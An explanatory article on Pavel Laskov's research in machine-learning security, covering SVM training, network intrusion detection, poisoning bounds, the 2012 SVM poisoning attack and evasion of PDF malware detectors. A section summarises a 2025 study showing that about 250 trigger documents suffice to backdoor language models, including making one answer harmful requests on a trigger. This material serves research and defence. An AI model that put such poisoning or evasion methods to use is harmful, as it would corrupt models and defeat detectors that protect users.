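# Pavel Laskov and the security of machine learning

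## Who is Pavel Laskov, and how did he come from kernel methods to computer security?

Pavel Laskov, born in Moscow in 1971, is a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning. He holds the Hilti Chair of Data and Application Security at the University of Liechtenstein. He builds learning systems that detect attacks on computers and works out how an attacker can defeat such systems. "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines", which he wrote in 2012 with Battista Biggio and Blaine Nelson, won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award in 2022. It is an early paper in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The field matters wherever people such as spammers, fraudsters and malware writers gain from a model's mistakes.

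His University of Liechtenstein staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Pavel Laskov*, outlines his career. He studied computer and systems engineering at the Moscow Institute of Radio, Electronics and Automation, then earned a master's degree (1994 to 1996) and a doctorate in computer science (1996 to 2001) at the University of Delaware, and spent the summer of 1996 at AT&T Research. From 2001 to 2009 he led projects and a research group at Fraunhofer FIRST, the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Architecture and Software Technology, in Berlin. He was a Heisenberg Fellow at the University of Tübingen from 2009 to 2014. Until 2018 he was a principal engineer at Huawei's European Research Center in Munich, where he led a team for "Big Data Threat Analysis". Since then he has been a full professor in Liechtenstein.

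Some of these dates are uncertain. The university dates the Moscow diploma to 1996. *Pavel Laskov, Ph.D*, a profile from Adlershof, the Berlin science park that housed his institute, gives 1994, the year he began at Delaware. The profile also describes the Heisenberg fellowship, a grant that the German Research Foundation awarded him in April 2009, as a post at Tübingen in addition to his Berlin one. Laskov (2008) already gave both affiliations in *CfP*, a call for papers from January of that year.

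### A thesis on moving surfaces

Laskov, later known for his work on kernels, wrote his doctoral thesis on computer vision. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Pavel Laskov* lists it under a title that begins "Extensions of differential-geometric algorithms" and gives the subject as "three-dimensional non-rigid motion and correspondence". His adviser was Chandrasekhar Kambhamettu. Given two three-dimensional scans of a surface that bends or stretches, such as a face, a program has to match each point in the first scan to the same point in the second and work out how the surface moved in between.

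One answer from this work uses Gaussian curvature, which measures how a surface bends at a given point. Laskov and Kambhamettu (2003) derived equations that relate the curvature before and after a movement to the movement itself, and combined them with older equations about the direction in which the surface faces. The combination was more accurate than either set of equations alone, and than ICP, a classical algorithm that repeatedly matches each point to its nearest neighbour.

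Laskov worked with learning methods from the start, though. His publication list at the University of Liechtenstein begins in 1996 with papers on recognising fingerspelling and gestures, and one of the early papers uses neural networks. A 2001 paper applies a kernel method to the motion problem from his thesis. By then he had also started a second line of research at Delaware, on training support vector machines, which led him to Berlin and to security.

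### Classifiers, kernels and anomalies

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Suppose a web server usually receives requests of about 500 bytes, and an administrator has labelled requests of 400, 500 and 600 bytes as benign and requests of 200 and 800 bytes as malicious. No single cut-off on length separates the classes, because the malicious requests lie on both sides of the benign ones. We can instead plot each request with two coordinates, x and x², where x is its length minus 500, in hundreds of bytes. The benign requests have x values of −1, 0 and 1, and the malicious ones have −3 and 3. The second coordinate is then 0 or 1 for benign requests and 9 for malicious ones, so the straight line x² = 5 separates the classes.

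A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that picks, among all the lines that separate the classes, the one with the widest margin. Here that line is x² = 5, four units from the nearest points on either side, which corresponds to cut-offs at about 276 and 724 bytes. Only the four points at the margin determine the line, so removing the 500-byte request would not change it. Where classes overlap, an SVM allows points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the line but penalizes them, and those points also affect where the line falls.

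The SVM needs only the similarity of each pair of points, not their new coordinates. The function that measures this similarity is called a kernel, and in this example it is k(x, z) = xz + x²z². Different kernels correspond to different coordinates, often a vast number of them, and let a method that can draw only straight lines produce curved boundaries.

Anomaly detection needs no labels. A program learns what normal data look like and flags whatever lies far from them. Given the same five requests without labels, it could compute their average length, 500 bytes, and flag any request whose length differs from that by more than 250 bytes. This rule catches the same two requests, but it would also flag a harmless upload of 900 bytes. Because unusual inputs need not be malicious, the key measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags.

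### Training support vector machines faster

To train an SVM is to find a weight αᵢ for every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ (+1 or −1). The weights solve the following problem:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

Examples with weight zero drop out of the finished classifier, and C limits the influence of any one example. The double sum causes difficulty because it runs over every pair of examples, so 10,000 examples make a table of 100 million similarities. Laskov (2002) recalls in *Feasible Direction Decomposition Algorithms for Training Support Vector Machines* that general-purpose optimisation software in the 1990s could handle a few hundred examples, while users were asking for methods that could handle a hundred thousand or a million.

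Edgar Osuna and colleagues had proposed a solution in 1997 called decomposition, which freezes all but a few of the weights, solves the small problem that remains, and repeats with another few. The speed of convergence depends on which weights are chosen, and a more or less random choice converges very slowly. Laskov's rule for choosing them, which he had first presented in *An Improved Decomposition Algorithm for Regression Support Vector Machines*, uses the classifier's threshold, the constant that fixes where the boundary lies. Given its current weight, each example confines the threshold to some interval. If all the intervals have a value in common, the weights are optimal and training can stop. Otherwise, the algorithm re-optimises the weights of the examples whose intervals conflict most, taking half from each end.

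Laskov proved that, for classification, his rule selects the same examples as one Thorsten Joachims had already published, so it was no faster. But Joachims's rule relied on labels of +1 and −1, while Laskov's also works for regression, where the model predicts a number. He tested it on a regression problem with 400 features from the KDD Cup 1998, a data-mining contest. With 10,000 examples, training took nearly 26 hours without decomposition and about 83 minutes with it. With 500 examples, decomposition only halved the time. It also made the solution slightly inexact, about 0.05 per cent short of the best value on the largest problem.

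Decomposition still presupposes that all the data are there when training begins, and network traffic keeps coming. In Berlin, Laskov took up a procedure that Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio had published in 2001 and that, by his account, hardly anyone was using. It updates an SVM exactly, one example at a time. Laskov, Gehl and colleagues (2006), in *Incremental Support Vector Learning*, set out how it works:

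1. A new example c arrives with weight zero. If the present classifier already puts it on the right side and outside the margin, nothing needs to change.
2. Otherwise its weight αc has to grow. The weights of the examples exactly on the margin, and the threshold, shift in compensation so that those examples stay on the margin. The shift is proportional to the growth of αc, and a small system of linear equations gives the proportions.
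3. The proportions hold until some example changes its status: a margin example's weight reaches 0 or C, or another example arrives at the margin. The procedure stops there, recomputes the proportions and goes on.
4. It ends when the new example itself reaches the margin, or when its weight reaches C.

The result is the same classifier that training from scratch would produce. Running the steps backwards removes an example from the SVM just as exactly.

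In the paper, Laskov and his co-authors, among them Klaus-Robert Müller, proved that an example that has just joined the margin set cannot leave it immediately, provided that the kernel meets the standard condition of producing a positive semi-definite matrix of similarities. They also profiled the program and found that it spent most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory, not calculating. A new storage layout made training 5 to 20 times faster. They extended the method to one-class learning, the SVM's version of anomaly detection. Memory still limited the number of examples, and they did not expect the exact method to handle more than tens of thousands. A cruder variant that kept only 150 examples in memory, about 2 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, lost about 10 per cent in accuracy.

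The proportions in the second step also measure how far a trained classifier moves when a single training example changes, which matters for the rest of Laskov's career. Engineers can use this information to save time, but it would also be useful to an attacker who can slip an example into the training data.

### Intrusion detection in Berlin

A security project helped fund much of the work on incremental learning. Laskov led MIND (Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection), a project at Fraunhofer FIRST funded by Germany's research ministry, and the 2006 paper on SVMs acknowledges its support. According to Adlershof, the project aimed to find patterns in recorded internet traffic that point to attacks or misuse, including previously unseen attacks, with few false alarms. A successor, ReMIND, ran until 2010 and concentrated on recognising attacks in real time, so that a system could stop incoming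 malicious packets.

Most intrusion detection then relied on signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks and cannot catch an attack that no one has yet described. Anomaly detection can in principle catch new attacks, but earlier systems raised too many false alarms to be practical, and many looked only at simple features such as packet headers or the frequency of single bytes.

Laskov worked on improvements mainly with Konrad Rieck, then a researcher at the same institute. Rieck later held posts in Göttingen and Braunschweig and now leads the chair of machine learning and security at the Technical University of Berlin (BIFOLD, *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*). In *Detecting Unknown Network Attacks using Language Models*, Rieck and Laskov (2006) treated network traffic as text. They described each connection by its n-grams, the sequences of n consecutive bytes that occur in it. One known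 attack on Microsoft's web server contains the string "%%35c". The server decodes "%35" as the digit 5, which leaves "%5c", and then decodes that as a backslash, which lets the request reach outside the folder it should stay in. The 3-grams of that string, such as "%35" and "35c", are far more frequent in the attack than in ordinary web traffic.

Finding outliers requires a distance between connections, and the obvious way of computing it quickly becomes impractical because there are nearly 17 million possible 3-grams of bytes and about a trillion 5-grams. Rieck and Laskov stored the n-grams of each connection in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. "Bank" and "band", for example, separate only at the last letter. A program compares two connections by going down both trees together, and it can skip everything below a branch that only one tree has. The time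 needed grows only in proportion to the length of the connections.

The Kulczynski coefficient was the most successful similarity measure for web and file-transfer traffic. It averages the share of the first connection's n-grams that also appear in the second and the share of the second's that also appear in the first. If one connection has 10 n-grams, the other has 20, and they have 5 in common, the coefficient is ½(5/10 + 5/20) = 0.375.

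An anomaly detector then uses these scores. One detector they tried was the quarter-sphere SVM, which Laskov had introduced in 2004 with Christin Schäfer and Igor Kotenko. It uses a kernel to find the centre of all the data and gives each connection an anomaly score based on its distance from that centre. Another, Zeta, compares a connection's average distance to its nearest neighbours with the distances among those neighbours, so a point on the edge of a tight cluster gets a high anomaly score.

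The standard test data, from an American evaluation in 1999, were old and flawed, so Rieck and Laskov built their own. They set up five virtual servers running Windows, Linux and Solaris, had members of the laboratory generate normal web, file-transfer and mail traffic, and asked a penetration tester to launch 27 kinds of attack. Each test drew 1,000 connections at random, between 2 and 14 per cent of them malicious (Rieck and Laskov, 2007, *Language Models for Detection of Unknown Attacks in Network Traffic*), and the results were averaged over 30 runs. With the best n for each protocol, the detector found more than 80 per cent of the attacks with no false positives. It caught every instance of 18 of the 27 attack types without a false alarm.

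Snort, a widely used signature-based detector, did clearly worse, although all but one of the attacks had been public for months before the version they tested was released. Sometimes it had no matching signature. In one case, the attacker had only replaced the mail command "HELO" with the equally valid "EHLO".

These results are good, but they have limits. Finding no false positives in 30 samples of 1,000 connections does not rule out one false alarm in every hundred thousand, and a busy server soon handles that many. The normal traffic came from one laboratory. The best n also differed between protocols, and an administrator facing unknown attacks cannot know in advance which to pick. To address this last problem, Rieck and Laskov tried replacing n-grams with whole words, split at spaces and punctuation. The word model reached the same accuracy, but only when they allowed a false positive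 rate of about 0.5 per cent. The method also missed some attacks. To find all four instances of the "%%35c" attack, their opening example, the detector had to flag nearly 10 per cent of harmless traffic.

### When the data come from an opponent

All of this assumes, as most of machine learning does, that the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on come from the same source, or in statistical terms, the same distribution. Without some such assumption, good performance on past data would be no reason to expect good performance on new data.

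In *Learning intrusion detection*, Laskov, Düssel and colleagues (2005) tested how well intrusion detectors handle types of attack that were absent from their training data. They compared methods that learn from labelled attacks with anomaly detectors, which use no labels, on a public collection of connection records in which they fixed the share of attacks at 5 per cent. When the test data contained the same types of attack as the training data, the best labelled method, a decision tree, caught 95 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. When they added new types, every labelled method became markedly worse, the SVM least so. The anomaly detectors hardly changed, as expected, since every attack is unknown to them. They had been less accurate than the labelled methods on the familiar attacks, but on the new ones the two groups performed about equally well.

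That experiment changed the source of the data only once, whereas a real attacker keeps adapting to the detector. If a filter learns to block one kind of message, the spammer has a reason to send another. Collecting more data would not correct this shift, because the attacker picks whatever inputs the model handles worst. In 2007 Laskov and Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised a workshop on the problem, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to its abstract, adversaries manipulate training data and vary their attacks to defeat new systems.

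The first is poisoning, an attack that adds crafted examples to the training data so that the learned model makes errors. The detector described earlier flags requests more than 250 bytes from the average of 500. An attacker who wants to get an 800-byte request through first sends three harmless requests of 700 bytes, none of which raises an alarm. If the detector keeps learning from incoming traffic, its average rises to 575, and the 800-byte request passes because it is now only 225 bytes away.

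The second is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it, without changing the training data. Here the attacker would trim the malicious request from 800 bytes to 740, which puts it at a distance of 240, close enough to pass. Exchanging "HELO" for "EHLO" got past Snort's hand-written signatures in the same way.

Poisoning is a particular worry for the kind of system Laskov had been building, a detector that needs no labels and updates itself with each new connection. Such a detector saves the administrator a lot of work, but it also learns from data that anyone on the internet can send it. In his January 2008 call for papers for a journal issue he edited with Lippmann, Laskov asked how much effort an adversary would need to subvert or evade a learning system, and how much accuracy would be lost by making the system more robust.

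## How much training data must an attacker control to corrupt a learning system?

Laskov and Marius Kloft, a machine-learning researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, gave a first precise answer in a study of how to defeat an intrusion detection system. ReMIND, the project behind Laskov's work on real-time intrusion detection, helped fund the study.

Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed a way to analyse one algorithm and one attack at a time. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, explain why they kept to single cases. They doubted that the "security of machine learning" has one general answer. They also thought that experiments could never guarantee security, because an experiment shows what happens on average and an attacker looks for the exception. Their procedure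 has four steps:

1. Describe the learning system and the attack formally, including what the attacker wants, knows and can change.
2. State the attacker's constraints, such as the share of traffic under their control or the number of false alarms they can cause before someone notices.
3. Find the best attack within those constraints, by proof or by numerical optimisation.
4. Calculate a limit on what that attack can achieve, or on the effort it takes.

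### Dragging the mean

Kloft and Laskov applied the procedure to a detector that works like the earlier request-length example, but in many dimensions. It starts from the mean of n harmless examples, accepts any input within a fixed radius of that mean, and updates the mean with the inputs it accepts.

An attacker who wants to get a malicious input accepted does best to send a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that input. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a point farther in would move the mean less. The accepted region moves with the mean, so the attacker places the next point at the new edge. How far i such points can move the mean depends on what the detector does with its old data.

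If the learner starts with n training points and never discards any, the i-th attack point is one of n + i points and moves the mean by only 1/(n + i) of a radius. In total, i attack points move the mean by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. To move it by D radii, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with D. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave a new proof.

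A detector that keeps all its training points adapts more and more slowly, which defeats the purpose of updating it. With a fixed window of n points, each new point replaces an old one, and every attack point moves the mean by 1/n of a radius. After i attack points the mean has moved i/n radii, so the number of attack points needed grows only in proportion to the distance. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point most similar to the new one, which should keep the window varied. In simulations the mean still moved steadily, and in high dimensions it moved faster than under the simpler rule.

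In both cases the attacker sends all the traffic. If only a fraction v of the new points comes from the attacker, the harmless points pull the mean back. Once the mean has moved D radii, each attack point moves it forward by 1/n, and each harmless point moves it back by D/n on average. These movements cancel out when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds v/(1 − v), however long the attack lasts.

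With n = 1,000, an attacker who wants to shift the mean by 5 radii needs about 147,400 points against a detector that keeps all its data and 5,000 against one with a fixed window. An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the traffic cannot expect to shift it that far, because the expected shift stays below 0.053 radii.

For these results, Kloft and Laskov deliberately assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the position of the mean at every moment. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. Besides, anyone who can watch the traffic to a server can estimate the mean. Kloft and Laskov also assumed that the attacker can add points but cannot change or delete existing ones, and that the detector starts from clean data.

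The proof of the v/(1 − v) bound makes a more questionable assumption, that the average of the harmless traffic never changes. But administrators update such a detector because normal traffic does change, and the bound does not cover an attacker who pushes the detector in the same direction as a genuine trend.

### How much traffic real attacks would need

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov used web requests recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random and generated 69 attacks of 20 types with Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testers. They described each request by its 3-grams.

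All 20 types of attack lay outside the accepted region, but only by 0.058 to 0.179 radii. Setting v/(1 − v) equal to that distance gives the smallest share of traffic an attacker would have to control to expect to succeed. This share ranges from 5.5 per cent, for an attack on the program ALT-N WebAdmin, to 15.2 per cent, for one on the WebDAV component of Microsoft's web server. Kloft and Laskov (2010) had reported the same range in a preprint of the article.

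They then simulated the poisoning. For the WebDAV attack, an attacker who controlled 14 per cent of the traffic failed and one who controlled 16 per cent succeeded. The journal version adds the WebAdmin attack, for which 4.5 per cent was too little and 6 per cent was enough. The predictions held at both ends of the range, but the simulations covered only two of the 20 attacks and the traffic came from one institute.

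The exponential bound offers little protection in practice because the distances are so short. To move the mean of 1,000 points by 0.179 radii, an attacker needs 179 points against a detector with a fixed window and about 196 against one that keeps everything. Only harmless traffic, which steadily pulls the mean back, makes the attack much harder.

That pull works only as long as the detector accepts the harmless traffic. As the mean moves, some harmless points end up outside the radius, the detector discards them, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard: the system monitors its false positive rate and stops learning, or returns to an earlier safe state, when the rate exceeds a limit α. The bound on the expected displacement becomes

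(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

When v is 5 per cent and α is 0.5 per cent, a limit that worked in Kloft and Laskov's tests, the bound is 0.058 instead of 0.053. The proof also requires the harmless data to be spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, which may not hold for some kernels. The safeguard also depends on a reliable estimate of the false positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggested storing traffic for a day or so before the detector learns from it.

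Kloft and Laskov considered having to generate 5 to 20 per cent of the traffic a serious obstacle for an attacker on a busy site, where so many requests would be very expensive. It is not a serious obstacle on a quiet site. If a server receives 1,000 harmless requests a day, an attacker can account for 15.2 per cent of the traffic by sending about 180 more.

The attacker also has to turn the calculated points into real requests, and finding the byte string that best matches a given set of 3-gram counts is computationally intractable. Kloft and Laskov instead approximated it by joining normal requests in suitable proportions. An attacker could put the result in a part of the request that the server ignores, though its length might attract attention. When the attacker used these approximations and controlled all the traffic, the mean moved about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts. Even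 so, the attacker had to replace only 2 to 35 per cent of a window of 250 points.

### Poisoning a support vector machine

A mean is one of the simplest things a program can learn. According to the University of Liechtenstein, Laskov, Battista Biggio and Blaine Nelson were working together in Tübingen in 2011 and wondered whether manipulated data could also defeat the far more complex algorithms in common use.

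Nelson, who had co-written the 2006 analysis of the detector that keeps everything, came from the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Tübingen lists him as a postdoctoral researcher from March 2011. He evidently came on a Humboldt fellowship, because the Humboldt Foundation lists Laskov and Andreas Zell as hosts of one in machine learning and computer security that began on 1 March. Biggio had finished a doctorate at the University of Cagliari in 2010, and Biggio's web page lists a stay in Tübingen as a visiting researcher in 2011. They chose the SVM because it was popular and had a solid theory.

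Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, asked where an attacker should place one extra training point, with a label of the attacker's choice, to do the most damage. Kloft's attacker had wanted to get one particular input accepted, whereas this one wants the classifier to make as many errors as possible. The attacker measures the damage on a validation set, a separate sample of labelled examples (xₖ, yₖ), by the hinge loss:

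L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)).

Here f is the output of the SVM after training on the original data plus the poison point x_c. A validation example adds nothing to L if it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and outside the margin. Otherwise, it adds more the farther it is from that region.

The attacker could try many positions and retrain the SVM for each, but even a small image has hundreds of coordinates, which is too many to search this way. A gradient would help, since it gives the direction in which L rises fastest. But it is hard to compute because x_c affects L mainly through training, which is itself an optimisation problem.

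The structure of the SVM solves this. Suppose the poison point moves so little that no example reaches or leaves the margin. Only the weights of the margin examples and the threshold b then have to adjust. For a tiny move, this gives one linear equation for each margin example s, and one more to keep the sum of the weighted labels at zero:

Σⱼ Qₛⱼ dαⱼ + yₛ db = −α_c dQₛ_c and Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0,

where Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), α_c is the weight of the poison point, and the sums run over the margin examples. Solving the equations shows how fast each weight and the threshold change, and from these rates the attacker can calculate the gradient of L. Incremental SVM learning, which Laskov had studied in Berlin, solves nearly the same equations when the weight of a new example grows.

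In a small example, a linear SVM with C = 1 learns from two training points at (1, 0) labelled +1 and one at (−1, 0) labelled −1. Its boundary is the vertical axis. The attacker then adds a poison point at (1, h) labelled −1. At h = 0 the boundary doesn't move, despite the false label. As h grows, the SVM's output becomes f = x₁ − h·x₂ and the boundary tilts smoothly, reaching 45 degrees at h = 1. A validation example at (1, 2) labelled +1 has a loss of 2h, so the gradient points upwards, and the SVM misclassifies that example once h passes 0.5. At h ≈ 1.41 the poison point reaches the margin, which changes the set of margin examples, and the attacker has to set up new equations.

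The full attack copies an example from one class and flips its label. It then moves the point a short way along the gradient, updates the SVM with the incremental procedure, and repeats these two steps until the loss hardly increases. It may stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. Since the kernel enters the gradient only through its derivatives, the attack also works for curved boundaries and produces a point in the original input space. Earlier attacks on kernel methods, including Kloft and Laskov's, produced points in the kernel's own coordinates, and such points need not match any real input.

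### One bad image in a hundred

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using SVMs that separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. They trained each SVM on 100 images, gave the attacker 500 for validation, and measured the error on about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they showed, a single poison image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. A mislabelled image that the attack had not yet altered raised the error much less. The attack changed the images visibly, for instance by straightening the lower stroke of a 7 until it resembled a 1.

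These were individual examples. When they averaged over many random samples and added more poison points, the error rose steadily with the share of poison but varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to the small data sets. They did not try larger training sets, where C caps the weight of a single point while the number of honest examples grows, so the jump in error from one image is weak evidence of how an SVM trained on 100,000 would behave.

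The paper's attack requires the attacker to know the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, though a similar data set could serve as a substitute. The attacker must also choose the label of the poison point. This isn't possible with a spam filter that learns from its users' decisions, because a spammer can send any message but cannot make people mark it as harmless. Finally, the attacker has to turn the calculated features back into a real object, which is easy for an image, whose features are its pixels, but much harder for an email.

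ICML's Test of Time Award honours papers presented at the conference ten years earlier. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee called the SVM paper one of the earliest and most impactful on poisoning and credited it with starting the thorough study of the problem. The paper cites earlier poisoning work on anomaly detectors, so its attack was not the first. According to the University of Liechtenstein, the committee chose it from the 244 papers of the 2012 conference.

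### Poisoning large language models

Large language models learn from text on the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger phrase.

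Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random gibberish. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these into the training data and trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models then wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data.

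The outcome therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, whereas Kloft and Laskov's bound depends only on the share. The two results probably differ because every harmless request pulls the detector's mean back, while clean text rarely contains the trigger and so does little to correct what the model has learned about it. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

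In the 2012 attack, Biggio and colleagues calculated the position of each poison point from the training data and the trained SVM, while the 250 documents follow a fixed procedure that requires neither. The SVM attack also lowers the classifier's overall accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test could reveal it. A backdoored model does well on such tests unless they happen to include the trigger.

Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the Wikipedia text used to train models, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one common training set. But they did not show that a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that models normally undergo before release. In a related experiment, in which a trigger switched a model's output from English to German, further training on clean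 text gradually weakened the backdoor. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex ones, such as malicious actions by an AI agent in particular situations, would require more documents.

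## Can a trained detector be fooled without touching its training data?

An attacker who cannot get examples into the training data can still try evasion. Laskov studied evasion of detectors for malicious PDF files, some of which he had built with Nedim Šrndić, a doctoral student he mentored at the University of Tübingen.

### Three detectors of malicious documents

PDF files suit attackers because people who distrust unknown programs still open documents. A malicious PDF typically exploits a flaw in the software that displays it to run the attacker's code. *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files* (Šrndić, 2017) describes three detectors that inspect such files without opening them. PJScan and its 2013 successor needed less than 30 milliseconds per file, while methods that open the file in a controlled environment can take several seconds.

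PJScan, from 2011, examines the JavaScript code inside a PDF. It reduces the code to a sequence of symbols such as "name" or "opening bracket", counts the runs of four symbols, and compares the counts with those of known malicious files. This works because harmless PDFs rarely contain more than trivial scripts, so anything that resembles real programming is suspicious. PJScan caught about 85 per cent of the malicious scripted files that antivirus programs already recognised, and 71 per cent of 52 that all those programs had missed. It also flagged 16 per cent of the harmless files that contained JavaScript, but few harmless files do, so this was only 0.37 per cent of all harmless files. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security used PJScan.

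Attackers can hide JavaScript in many places, and some malicious PDFs contain none. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) therefore ignores the code and uses the file's structure. A PDF is a tree of objects, and the names along a branch form a path. For instance, the path /Pages/Count leads to the number of pages, and /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. The detector checks which of several thousand paths occur in a file, and an SVM with a curved boundary uses them to classify it. Malicious files tend to have paths that start scripts and to lack ordinary ones, such as those for metadata.

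In laboratory tests this detector caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files, or 99.88 per cent, and flagged 10 of 90,834 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.011 per cent. The 2013 paper gives that rate as 0.0001 per cent, apparently because someone added a percentage sign to a fraction.

The results of a ten-week trial with weekly retraining were less favourable. The detector beat the best antivirus program on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of such programs, in seven of the ten weeks. But over the whole period it caught 87 per cent of the malicious files, while the antivirus program caught 93 per cent. Much of the gap came from a single week, when 1,842 files with identical structure arrived and the detector missed them all. The files differed in their bytes, but the detector represented them all as the same point, just on the benign side of its decision boundary.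 They probably came from one malware toolkit. Its makers had no reason to target a research prototype, so the evasion was accidental.

Hidost, published in 2016, merges similar paths, uses the values stored at their ends, and also handles Flash files. It caught more malicious PDFs than any antivirus program on VirusTotal. The test's labels came from those same programs, since a file counted as malicious if at least five of them flagged it.

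### A mistaken guess about curved boundaries

In their 2013 paper, Šrndić and Laskov also tried to evade their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knows the model but can only add content to a file, because removing something might break the attack. A decision tree was trivial to evade, and a linear SVM was also easy, since it gives each path a fixed weight and the attacker can add the paths that most strongly indicate a harmless file. This method fails against a curved boundary, because the effect of one path depends on which others are present.

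Šrndić and Laskov then tried a cruder attack, giving each malicious file all the paths of one very harmless-looking file. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) report in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that the number of malicious files the detector missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Šrndić and Laskov said they had no mathematical explanation for this robustness, but guessed that it came from the SVM's nonlinear transformation, which would be hard for an attacker to invert.

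The result was wrong because of a programming error, which Šrndić found when he later tried to reproduce it. The attack had copied its paths from the most harmless-looking *malicious* file. With the error fixed, the detector's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. Šrndić withdrew the claim in his thesis and remarked that other researchers would probably have found the error quickly if he and Laskov had released the code. By then, other work, some of it their own, had refuted the guess about nonlinear detectors.

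### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Biggio and Fabio Roli, also of the University of Cagliari, recall in *Wild Patterns* (2017) that the guess prompted them to ask what would happen if someone designed an attack specifically for nonlinear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, answered that question later in 2013. Five of its eight authors worked in Cagliari, and the others were Šrndić, Laskov and Blaine Nelson, who was by then in Potsdam.

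Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves this problem:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here d is how much the attacker has changed the input, and d_max is the most they can change it. The attacker moves the input a small step down the gradient of g, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step pushes d above d_max, the attacker moves the input back to the nearest permitted point.

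For example, the SVM that sorted web requests by length gives each request a score of g = (x² − 5)/4, where x is the length minus 500, in hundreds of bytes. A malicious request of 800 bytes has x = 3 and a score of 1. The gradient is positive there, so the attacker lowers the score by shortening the request. If they can remove at most 50 bytes, the score falls to 0.31 and the detector still catches the request. If they can remove 100, it falls to −0.25 and the request passes. A request of 723 bytes would also barely pass, but the defender could stop it by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore seeks the lowest score they can reach instead of stopping at the boundary.

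Following the gradient can also lead nowhere. It may end on a plateau where the score is still positive, or in a region that contained no training data, where the score means little. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to harmless data:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The xᵢ are n harmless examples, and k is a kernel that is large when x is close to xᵢ. The number h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets how much resemblance to the harmless examples matters relative to a low score. The extra term moves the input towards regions where harmless examples are common, but this route is less direct and may require more changes.

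### Ten added keywords

For the main test, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs and repeatedly split them into halves for training and testing. The detectors relied on counts of how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file, features that Davide Maiorca, one of the Cagliari authors, had developed earlier. The attacker could only increase these counts, by up to 50 in total. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless files.

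Linear SVMs almost always failed after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next. SVMs with a curved boundary took somewhat more additions to fool.

Neural networks appeared much more robust because of a weakness in the attack. The networks in the test produced a score g between 0 and 1, whose gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. The score is therefore almost flat around a file that the network classifies as malicious with high confidence, and the attack could hardly get started. The resemblance term gave the attack a direction to follow, and the networks then lost much of their apparent protection. The same term made the attack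 less successful against linear SVMs, whose gradient was already a good guide.

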